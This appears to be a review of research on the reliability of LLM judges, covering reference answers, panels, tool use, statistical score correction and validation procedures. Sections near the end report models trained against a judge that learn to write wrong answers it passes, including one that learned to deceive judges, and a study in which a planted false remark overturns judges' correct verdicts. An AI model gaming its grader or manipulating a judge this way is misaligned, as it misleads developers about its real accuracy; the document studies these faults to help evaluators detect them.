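A judge that sees only a list of accepted answers tends to reject correct answers that aren't on it. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people fact-check a sample of short answers to factual questions from an existing collection, instead of relying on the collection's reference lists. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that the collection marks wrong are factually correct.

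Of 624 answers used for development, a judge given only the reference list wrongly passed five and wrongly rejected 66. In most of the wrong rejections, the list was incomplete. A match with the list was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

Feng and colleagues designed a procedure called FactForm around this difference. The judge accepts any answer that matches the list and has no serious factual error. Otherwise, it consults a short note based on Wikipedia. A separate step prepares the note from the question alone, so the answer can't influence it. If an answer differs from the list and the note doesn't settle whether it is correct, the judge uses its own knowledge.

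FactForm and ordinary judges scored new answers from 0 to 1. The best ordinary judge took an average of 0.198 off correct answers, while FactForm took off 0.082. FactForm was slightly more lenient towards wrong answers, giving them an average of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the best ordinary judge. The average of these two errors was 0.077 for FactForm and 0.112 for the best ordinary judge.

Even without the retrieved facts, FactForm's average error was 0.087, well below 0.112. Most of the improvement therefore came from better instructions on how to use the reference, which didn't count every mismatch as a mistake.

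FactForm also costs about four times as much as an ordinary judge with a reference list. The best ordinary judge was still more accurate than FactForm on answers that the collection already marks correct, so the extra cost is hard to justify if the list is complete.

### What if the supplied facts have gaps?

An incomplete record can make a judge miss errors it would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with documents that define internet standards. An answer is wrong if it cites a document as current after a newer one has replaced it. The judges received the titles, dates and summaries of both documents and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements.

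The four judges each caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations with a correct record, and 31 to 46 without it. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught for each way the damaged record was presented.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of omissions |
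|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 of the 24 errors by reading about the documents, but only one when the record listed the old document as in force. In most of the missed cases, the judges raised no objection. Changing the wording to "no replacement recorded", which was true, made little difference.

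When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 valid documents as replaced, the same number as with no record, compared with none when the record was presented as authoritative. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record more than it helped them weigh it against the documents.

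A record with half the replacements missing is an extreme case. A rough calculation from these rates suggests that Gemini would catch more outdated citations without the record than with it if more than about 11% of the replacements were missing. The threshold for Claude is about 37%, because it caught fewer errors without help and relied less on the record.

### What should a judge be given?

A reference answer is the best choice when someone has checked it and the question has one correct answer, as most calculations and many factual questions do. It helps even when the judge can answer the question itself. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, a human-written reference raised its κ for choosing the correct one of two answers from 0.78 to 0.92. If the answer depends on hundreds of records, the developer should calculate it beforehand rather than expect the judge to work it out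 from a few passages.

The source document is a better choice for summaries, and probably for other tasks where good answers can differ. The judge may not need all of it. In one test, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. But when they gave it the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

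For questions with several correct answers, the judge needs a list of known answers and a way to check answers that aren't on it. The instructions should say that unlisted answers may still be right.

Giving the judge no reference answer or record is better than giving it an unchecked reference or a record with many gaps. Without either, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it should be able to answer the questions itself. A developer can test this on a small sample. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading some answers against a reference before trusting a judge to work without one.

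A developer can also test whether a judge uses its reference sensibly. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its judges mark three extra answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. A judge that gives good marks to the last two is rewarding something other than the correct legal analysis.

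## Do stronger judges, panels of judges or judges with tools solve the problem?

Stronger judges and judges with tools catch more plausible errors, but they still miss some. Panels rarely do better than their best member, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. There is hardly any evidence on whether stronger models, panels or tools would make judges less generous to vague answers.

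### Are stronger models better judges?

Stronger models are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as their JudgeBench scores show, but they still have biases. A judge that does well on one benchmark may also do badly on another. Norman and colleagues gave 21 judges the same pairwise prompt on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a difference of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

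The table shows six of the judges. The last two columns give how often a judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | Changed after swap, MT-Bench | Changed after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
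| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 12.7% | 38.0% |

The rankings shift partly because the 21 judges scored so close together on MT-Bench, with κ between 0.376 and 0.511, that a tiny difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, κ ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. A developer who needs a judge to catch errors should therefore choose one using a test with known right answers, such as JudgeBench.

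A judge can be consistent and still be biased. When the researchers repeated the same questions, Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdicts (0.992, where 1 is perfect consistency), yet it had the strongest position bias of all the judges. Swapping the order of the answers can reveal this bias, which repeating a question can't. Every pair appeared in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but Qwen's favoured position won about 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as consistent (0.988), and its favoured position won about 62%.

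Newer models don't always have less position bias. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 8.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 4.5 for GPT-4o. They switched off or limited reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better in normal use.

The finding that length hardly mattered to any of the 21 judges needs more caution, because a correlation between length and verdict doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. If the longer answers in a collection were slightly worse, a judge biased towards length could look unbiased. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges' choices with people's choices on the same pairs, in seven languages, and ten of its twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did.

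Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the effect of padding by adding a harmless stock text to answers from LLMBar. They compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax M2. Measured bias towards padding fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, and the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped fell from 32.0% to between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across the eight judges, more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts (r = −0.957), but even the best changed more than 10% of their verdicts.

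Larger or newer models weren't always more accurate judges. Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but on PandaLM, a broader set of answer pairs, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

### Can a newer judge be too strict?

Replacing GPT-4o with a frontier model can turn a judge that is more lenient than people into one that is stricter. *EJAI* (2026) describes an AI system for public debate about the environmental effects of data centres. Two AI judges checked whether the evidence supported the system's claims. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of 185 sampled claims as unsupported, people flagged 9.5% on average, and GPT-6-Astra flagged 13.5%.

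GPT-4o nevertheless had higher raw agreement with people, at 90.0% against 85.1% for GPT-6-Astra. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge, because a judge that flagged nothing would have matched about 90.5% of the human labels. The sample is too small, and the human labels too uncertain, to say whether GPT-6-Astra raised false alarms or found errors that people had missed.

Newer judges aren't always too strict. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three lawyers and three LLM judges marked 341 yes-or-no rubric items on answers to legal questions. The LLM judges agreed with the lawyers' majority view with a κ of 0.708 to 0.726, compared with 0.644 for individual lawyers. GPT-5.4's mistakes were fairly balanced, with 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false fails. If these are shares of all the items, as seems likely, its false-accept rate (the share of items deserving to fail that it passed)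 is higher than 5.6%.

A better model can improve judging without better instructions about what to check. Norman and colleagues gave every judge the same prompt, yet GPT-5.4's κ on JudgeBench was about twice GPT-4o's. However, none of these comparisons used answers that someone had deliberately made vague. The closest evidence is on overclaims, and the recent judges that Chen and colleagues tested missed most of them.

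### What could a panel gain?

A panel improves on its members only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and the panel follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the panel's accuracy is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the three judges are always wrong about the same answers, the panel is right 80% of the time, just like each member. The middle row of the next table covers the case where all the judges are wrong about the same 10% of answers and make their remaining errors independently.

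| How the judges err | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| Half of each judge's errors are common to all | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Always on the same answers | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, no number of extra judges can raise accuracy above 90%.

Majority voting can also catch fewer faults than a single judge when most judges miss them. Suppose each judge catches 32% of overclaims, roughly the average in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority of three would catch only 24%. If one objection were enough to flag a text, the panel would catch 69%, but three judges that each flag 5.5% of harmless edits would together flag about 16% of them. A panel meant to reduce leniency may therefore need a different voting rule, and the developer would have to decide how many false alarms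 to accept.

### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if the correlation is perfect. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6 votes.

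The judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
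|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) extended the sentence test to 32 judges and still found only about two effective votes. Swapping one or two of the strongest judges in a small panel for weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, though finding those swaps required labelled data.

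Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. Yang and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs when asked once, 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five. A judge that is right less than half the time shouldn't gain from majority voting even if its errors are independent, so this example is weak evidence that the errors are correlated. The evidence is stronger across all their repeated-vote panels on LLMBar, where predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 points and predictions that allowed for correlation were off by 0.8. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

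Judges can share mistakes even when they work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. It examined 84 errors that Jev had made with high confidence on graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay or a reply. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 94.8% of the time.

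The human labels may explain part of this. People disagreed with each other in 62 of the 72 cases where several had rated the text. On six of the seven datasets with graded criteria, Jev and all three ordinary judges gave lower ratings on average than people did, so their shared fault was not leniency. A panel of these judges would have been too strict, and adding more judges of the same kind would not have corrected that.

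### When is a panel worth using?

A panel is most useful when the developer can't tell which judge is best, because it protects against choosing a poor one. In Kohli's results, the panel did worse than the best judge on two datasets, but identifying that judge required labelled data.

Panels added little where researchers could pick the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models on right-or-wrong verdicts, the best three-judge panel reached 89.61%, which was 0.06 points above the best single judge, and cost three times as much to run. Letting the judges debate lowered accuracy. In PRIMEAPE, a panel of the five best judges scored slightly below the best one alone. *STRIVE* (2026), which covers judgments of plausibility, includes five items that all 11 judge set-ups got wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer.

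*GPBam* cites one encouraging study, of German exam scripts, in which the pooled marks of three judges were closer to the experts' marks than those of the best judge among them. When the judges had the full grading material, the gain was up to 0.15 on a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Pooling may work better for marks than for yes-or-no verdicts because one judge's strictness can offset another's generosity.

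None of these experiments tested whether a panel penalises vague answers, and none gave each panel member a different fault to look for. Assigning different checks might make the members' errors less alike, but that is a guess.

### Do tools help a judge find errors?

An ordinary judge has only the material in its prompt and what it already knows. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges with tools, explains that the decisive evidence may be elsewhere, such as in the result of running a program or on a live web page. A judge with tools can look for that evidence before giving its verdict.

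The clearest test of missed errors comes from chess. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 check statements such as "Qe4 attacks the bishop on b4", with and without tools that show where the pieces are and which squares they attack. Of 29 statements that four experienced players had all confidently marked wrong, GPT-5.4 missed 21% with the tools and 48% without them. It checked the same statements both times, so the gain came from the tools and not from being told where to look. This is further evidence that instructions are not the only way to improve a judge.

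In some of the remaining misses, a tool returned correct evidence but GPT-5.4 misread it or drew the wrong conclusion. When GPT-5.4 accepted a statement, the individual players agreed with it only 14% to 57% of the time, though the sample included just 15 accepted statements.

Tools did not solve the problem of missing information. The judge needed a list of important ideas, drawn from expert commentary, to check whether a commentary covered them. With that list, it was stricter than two players, crediting the commentaries with 33% of the ideas on average, compared with the players' 41% and 47%. A judge can therefore avoid being lenient towards omissions when it has a reference to check against.

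Tools also help judge the work of AI agents. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, collected 516 attempts at tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. Judges that could search or inspect the results scored an average of 0.13 higher than those that couldn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They still reached only 0.72. (The measure, F1, combines how many of the attempts a judge passed were really successful with how many of the successful attempts it passed.)

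Using tools for every answer is expensive. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had the judge search the web only when it was unsure, and withhold a verdict if it was still unsure. The developer picks an acceptable error rate and uses questions with known answers to set how sure the judge must be. With an acceptable error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B judged about 45% of TriviaQA answers without a search. A judge that is confident but wrong never searches. The method limits how often this happens on questions similar to those used to set the threshold, but it doesn't correct the mistakes. The tests covered only small judges and factual questions.

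### Can a false remark override the evidence?

A judge that has found the right evidence can still give the wrong verdict. In the opening example of *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. A judge with access to the database confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. The researchers then added a false remark that an expert had already found the work incomplete. The judge again confirmed the 200 rows but lowered its score to 0.70 and failed the work.

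They repeated the experiment with four judges on five datasets, adding a remark that contradicted the judge's first verdict. The remark overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and it affected every judge on every dataset. Even a hesitant remark from someone who said they had only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, a remark was more likely to make judges fail good work than pass bad work, so this is a different fault from leniency.

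The two Claude judges usually changed their verdicts out of deference. In 67% of the overturned verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% from Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the remark. These shares are approximate because three language models, including Opus itself, classified the cases. The Claude judges also gave in to the remark more often when they investigated for longer, but harder cases may have taken longer to investigate.

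A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews made Sonnet less likely to change its verdict when a remark contradicted it. Sonnet abandoned 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. The warning still helps a judge that is usually right. If Sonnet started with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 and every verdict was contradicted, it would end with about 72 correct without the warning and 78 with it. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of remark Sonnet would see, so it may work less well against other kinds.

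The main experiment compared judges with and without the remark, but didn't compare judges with and without tools. It shows that judges with tools can still be misled, but not whether tools make them easier or harder to mislead. It also didn't test the complaint about vague answers, because the judges had to decide whether a task was complete, not how informative an answer was.

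## What happens to benchmarks and training that rely on such a judge?

A lenient judge usually inflates systems' scores and narrows the gaps between them. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and two systems answer 60% and 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Their expected scores are 77% and 81.5%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 4.5 points.

Training against such a judge can do more damage, because the model can learn to write wrong answers that the judge passes. In one 2026 experiment, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

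### How does leniency distort a score?

A system's score includes both the right answers and the wrong answers that the judge passes. For the weaker system, this is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77. In general:

apparent score = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Here θ is the system's true accuracy, s is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes. With this judge, a system that is always wrong would score 50% and one that is always right would score 95%. Each point of real improvement therefore adds only 0.45 points to the score, and a benchmark would need about 3.6 times as many questions to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

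The judge also rejects some right answers, so at these error rates, systems that are right more than 91% of the time score too low.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

θ = (apparent score − f) / (s − f)

For the weaker system, this gives (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.45, or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. To estimate s and f, people mark a sample of answers and compare their marks with the judge's marks on the same answers.

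The sample also adds uncertainty. If it contains 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the method gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 70% for the weaker system, no matter how many questions the benchmark has. If people instead marked 200 of that system's answers and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 53% to 67%.

A judge corrected with human labels can be less informative than those labels alone. When half the answers are correct, the formula by Lee and colleagues implies that a judge must mark more than about 85% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones accurately to beat human marking alone. None of the seven judges they tested against user votes from Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

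The same 200 labels would give a more precise estimate of the gap between the two systems, with an interval of about 8 to 13 points, but only if the judge has the same error rates for both.

### When does the correction fail?

The correction can widen a false lead when the false-accept rate differs between systems. Suppose the weaker system's wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge passes 70% of them instead of 50%. That system scores 85%, above the better system's 81.5%. Correcting both scores with a false-accept rate of 50% gives 77.8% and 70%, so the false lead grows from 3.5 points to 7.8. Dividing by s − f magnifies the error, more so for poor judges because their s − f is smaller.

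A difference of this size occurred on the claim-checking task in ReaLMistake, where GPT-4 Turbo's false-accept rate was almost twice as high for GPT-4's answers as for Llama 2's.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real case in which the correction made a reversed result worse. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the estimates.

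| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

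In biology, s − f was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates avoided a confident wrong result, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

Prediction-powered inference, in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = share right in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − its pass rate on the sample)

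The weight λ gets smaller as the judge gets worse, so with a very poor judge the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The method needs a labelled sample from each system, which raises the cost. It was the best of these methods, but in biology it still overstated Gemma's lead.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when the sample has a different share of right answers from the benchmark, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased then. Using a random sample of each system's benchmark answers avoids bias from differences in either the share of right answers or the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a different method, which can allow the judge's error rates to vary between groups of answers.

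### What happens when a model trains to please the judge?

Training can change the false-accept rate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself without a reference answer. The training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had passed and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play.

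After two rounds, the judge's scores suggested great progress. To check, Zhou had a program compare each final answer with an answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected training, so the model couldn't learn to satisfy it. The table shows the results on 1,319 test questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passed | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
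| Wrong answers passed by Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Wrong answers passed by Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Wrong answers passed by Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Wrong answers passed by all three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The first two rows are averages over three training runs. The other rows come from the one run in which the panel of three judges did best. Across the three runs, the panel passed an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

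A human-labelled sample from before the training would not have revealed the problem. With the judge's old error rates, the correction formula turns a 93.8% pass rate into an estimated accuracy of about 92%, more than four times the true accuracy.

The panel's main weakness was that each judge passed too many wrong answers. Their errors were also correlated, but even with independent errors, about 497 wrong answers would have got past all three judges after training, compared with the 581 that did. When Zhou trained the model against the whole panel, the share of wrong answers that all three passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge outside the panel also passed wrong answers from this model.

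Training on the judge's reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed.

Making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's nearly stopped it from passing wrong answers. On a subset of 128 questions, it passed 1.2% of them, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. But the judge has to be able to answer the question itself. On programming tasks, the same instruction made a weaker judge slightly worse.

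Zhou chose conditions that made the problem severe. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could pass. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. When Gemma-3-12B was both model and judge, three of five training runs showed the inflation.

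Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern using a different training method and models that wrote out their working. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 unseen GSM8K questions after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Judge's pass rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B as judge | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
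| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 69% to 90% | 61% to 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |
| Correct answers | – | 61% to 65% |

Larger Qwen2.5 judges were harder to fool, but size alone did not prevent mistakes. Late in training, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families accepted between 47% and 89% of a smaller model's wrong answers.

Even the 7B judge in the table accepted some fluent but wrong answers. In one problem, three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model got all three numbers right but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

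Across 12 combinations of model and judge, the average accuracy of each model's most likely answers never rose by more than four points. With more random sampling, accuracy did rise early in training, mostly because the models produced their most likely answers more often.

A model that learns to get high scores from one judge can also get inflated scores on benchmarks that use another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learned to deceive judges and then beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

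None of these experiments tested whether a judge that overlooks vagueness makes a model vaguer. That seems plausible, because such a judge doesn't penalize the model for leaving out details that it might get wrong.

### Do inflated scores change the results in practice?

In search evaluation, for example, researchers now often replace human markers with language models. The marker grades how well each passage answers a query, and those grades determine each search system's score.

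*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with trained human assessors on two standard collections, from 2019 and 2020. The models judged each passage as relevant or not, and graded it from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The table shows the 2019 results as shares of all passages judged.

| Judge | Too high, yes or no | Too low, yes or no | Too high, graded | Too low, graded |
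|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8% | 3.7% | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 11.1% | 49.7% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 7.5% | 54.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 10.3% |

The 2020 results were similar. The false-accept rates are higher than the figures for yes-or-no judgments because the yes-or-no figures include relevant passages, which a judge can't overrate on a two-point scale. Most errors on the graded scale were mild, such as calling an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant. The models' confidence was about the same for wrong grades as for right ones, so ignoring low-confidence grades wouldn't help much.

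In pairwise comparison, the judges reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases when the two passages swapped places. They chose the worse passage in both orders in only 4% to 10% of cases. These results resemble GPT-4 Turbo's pairwise results on vague answers.

Surface wording could also raise the grades. When Yu and colleagues added the query itself to the start of irrelevant passages, Gemma gave most of them the top grade, though Mistral and Qwen made this mistake much less often. The judges had at most about 8 billion parameters, so these error rates may not apply to frontier models.

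Inflated grades don't necessarily change which search system ranks first. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 812 pairs of queries and Brazilian legal documents, and used the grades to rank 15 search systems. The models graded too generously, with an average error of 0.46 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2. Yet the rankings often closely matched those from human grades when the measure used to score the systems gave more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results. The rankings were less reliable when the measure only counted how many relevant documents a system found.

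The rankings probably held up because a document gets the same inflated grade whichever system finds it. But chatbots write their own answers, so a judge can favour one system's style. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted. The table shows how many of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots each judge ranked in the same order as humans did. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

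| Judge | Pairs in the same order | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 of 36 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 of 36 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 36 | 0.17 |

This shows that changing the judge can change the result of a comparison, but not that Haiku is a more accurate judge than Opus, because users can prefer a wrong answer. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a judge's bias. For 16 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, up to 100 verdicts from GPT-6 Luna did not reliably identify the system that people preferred.

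### How much does reliability vary by task?

GPT-6 Luna did badly here, but in Arunkumar V.'s test it was the best of three judges at recognising useful explanations. A judge's record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

Bavaresco and colleagues showed this on a larger scale with JUDGE-BENCH, a different benchmark from the similarly named JudgeBench. It combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had judged. On tasks where the judge chooses between categories, GPT-4o's agreement with people (κ) averaged 0.28, but it varied enormously:

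| Task | GPT-4o's κ |
|---|---|
| Following ordinary instructions | 0.84 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 |
| Following instructions, with misleading answers | 0.58 |
| Steps in common-sense reasoning | 0.16 |
| Safety of medical answers | 0.01 |
| Safety of conversations | −0.20 to −0.24 |

Some of these tasks are hard for people too. In two of the three sets of safety ratings for conversations, individual people's agreement with the overall human verdict was only 0.27 and 0.32. But human disagreement doesn't explain all the variation. On tasks with graded ratings, every model tested agreed more with non-experts than with experts, so checking a judge against crowd workers may make it look more reliable than it would be in specialist work.

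### How can a developer validate a judge?

A developer should test the judge on the task it will actually do. The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. **Label real answers.** Take a random sample from each system under comparison and have qualified people mark it without seeing the judge's verdicts. Check some labels twice, because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, human mistakes distort the estimates of the judge's error rates. Also check that length or formatting doesn't predict the labels.
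2. **Plant vagueness.** Remove figures, conditions and other useful details from good answers while keeping every statement true. In the arthritis example, "The drug reduces pain" would replace the sentence with the 12% reduction and the age of the patients.
3. **Plant errors.** Change one fact at a time, such as 12% to 42%. Include kinds of error that the systems really make, and keep overclaims in a separate group.
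4. **Add controls.** Reword or reformat other answers without changing their meaning or level of detail. Have people confirm that the planted faults matter and that the controls are harmless.
5. **Run the judge exactly as planned.** Use the final prompt, scale and reference material. In pairwise comparison, show every pair in both orders.
6. **Report each rate separately.** Give the false-accept rate and the share of right answers rejected for each system, the miss rate for each kind of planted fault, and the share of controls that changed the verdict.
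7. **Fix the judge's version.** Record the exact model, prompt and settings, and repeat the test if any of them changes. The developer can run a new judge on the same labelled answers, so this needn't require new labels.

The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates part of this by generating changes that should reverse a verdict and changes that shouldn't affect it.

The developer should compare each test's miss rate with the result for the controls and not average the tests. An average could hide the fact that a judge catches nearly every wrong number but no vagueness.

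If developers train a model against the judge, they also need answers the judge never influences, like Zhou's hidden key. They should label new answers as training continues, because the false-accept rate measured before training may no longer apply.

### What if there is money for only a few labels?

A small random sample may contain too few wrong answers to measure the false-accept rate. If a system is right 90% of the time, 200 of its answers will include only about 20 wrong ones. A measured false-accept rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 22 points. If there were 100 wrong answers, it would be about 10 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

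For graded scores, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which answers people should label. The judge and several other models first score every answer, which shows how closely the judge agrees with those models overall. The method then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which that agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only that sample, and their labels are used to estimate how well the judge agrees with people.

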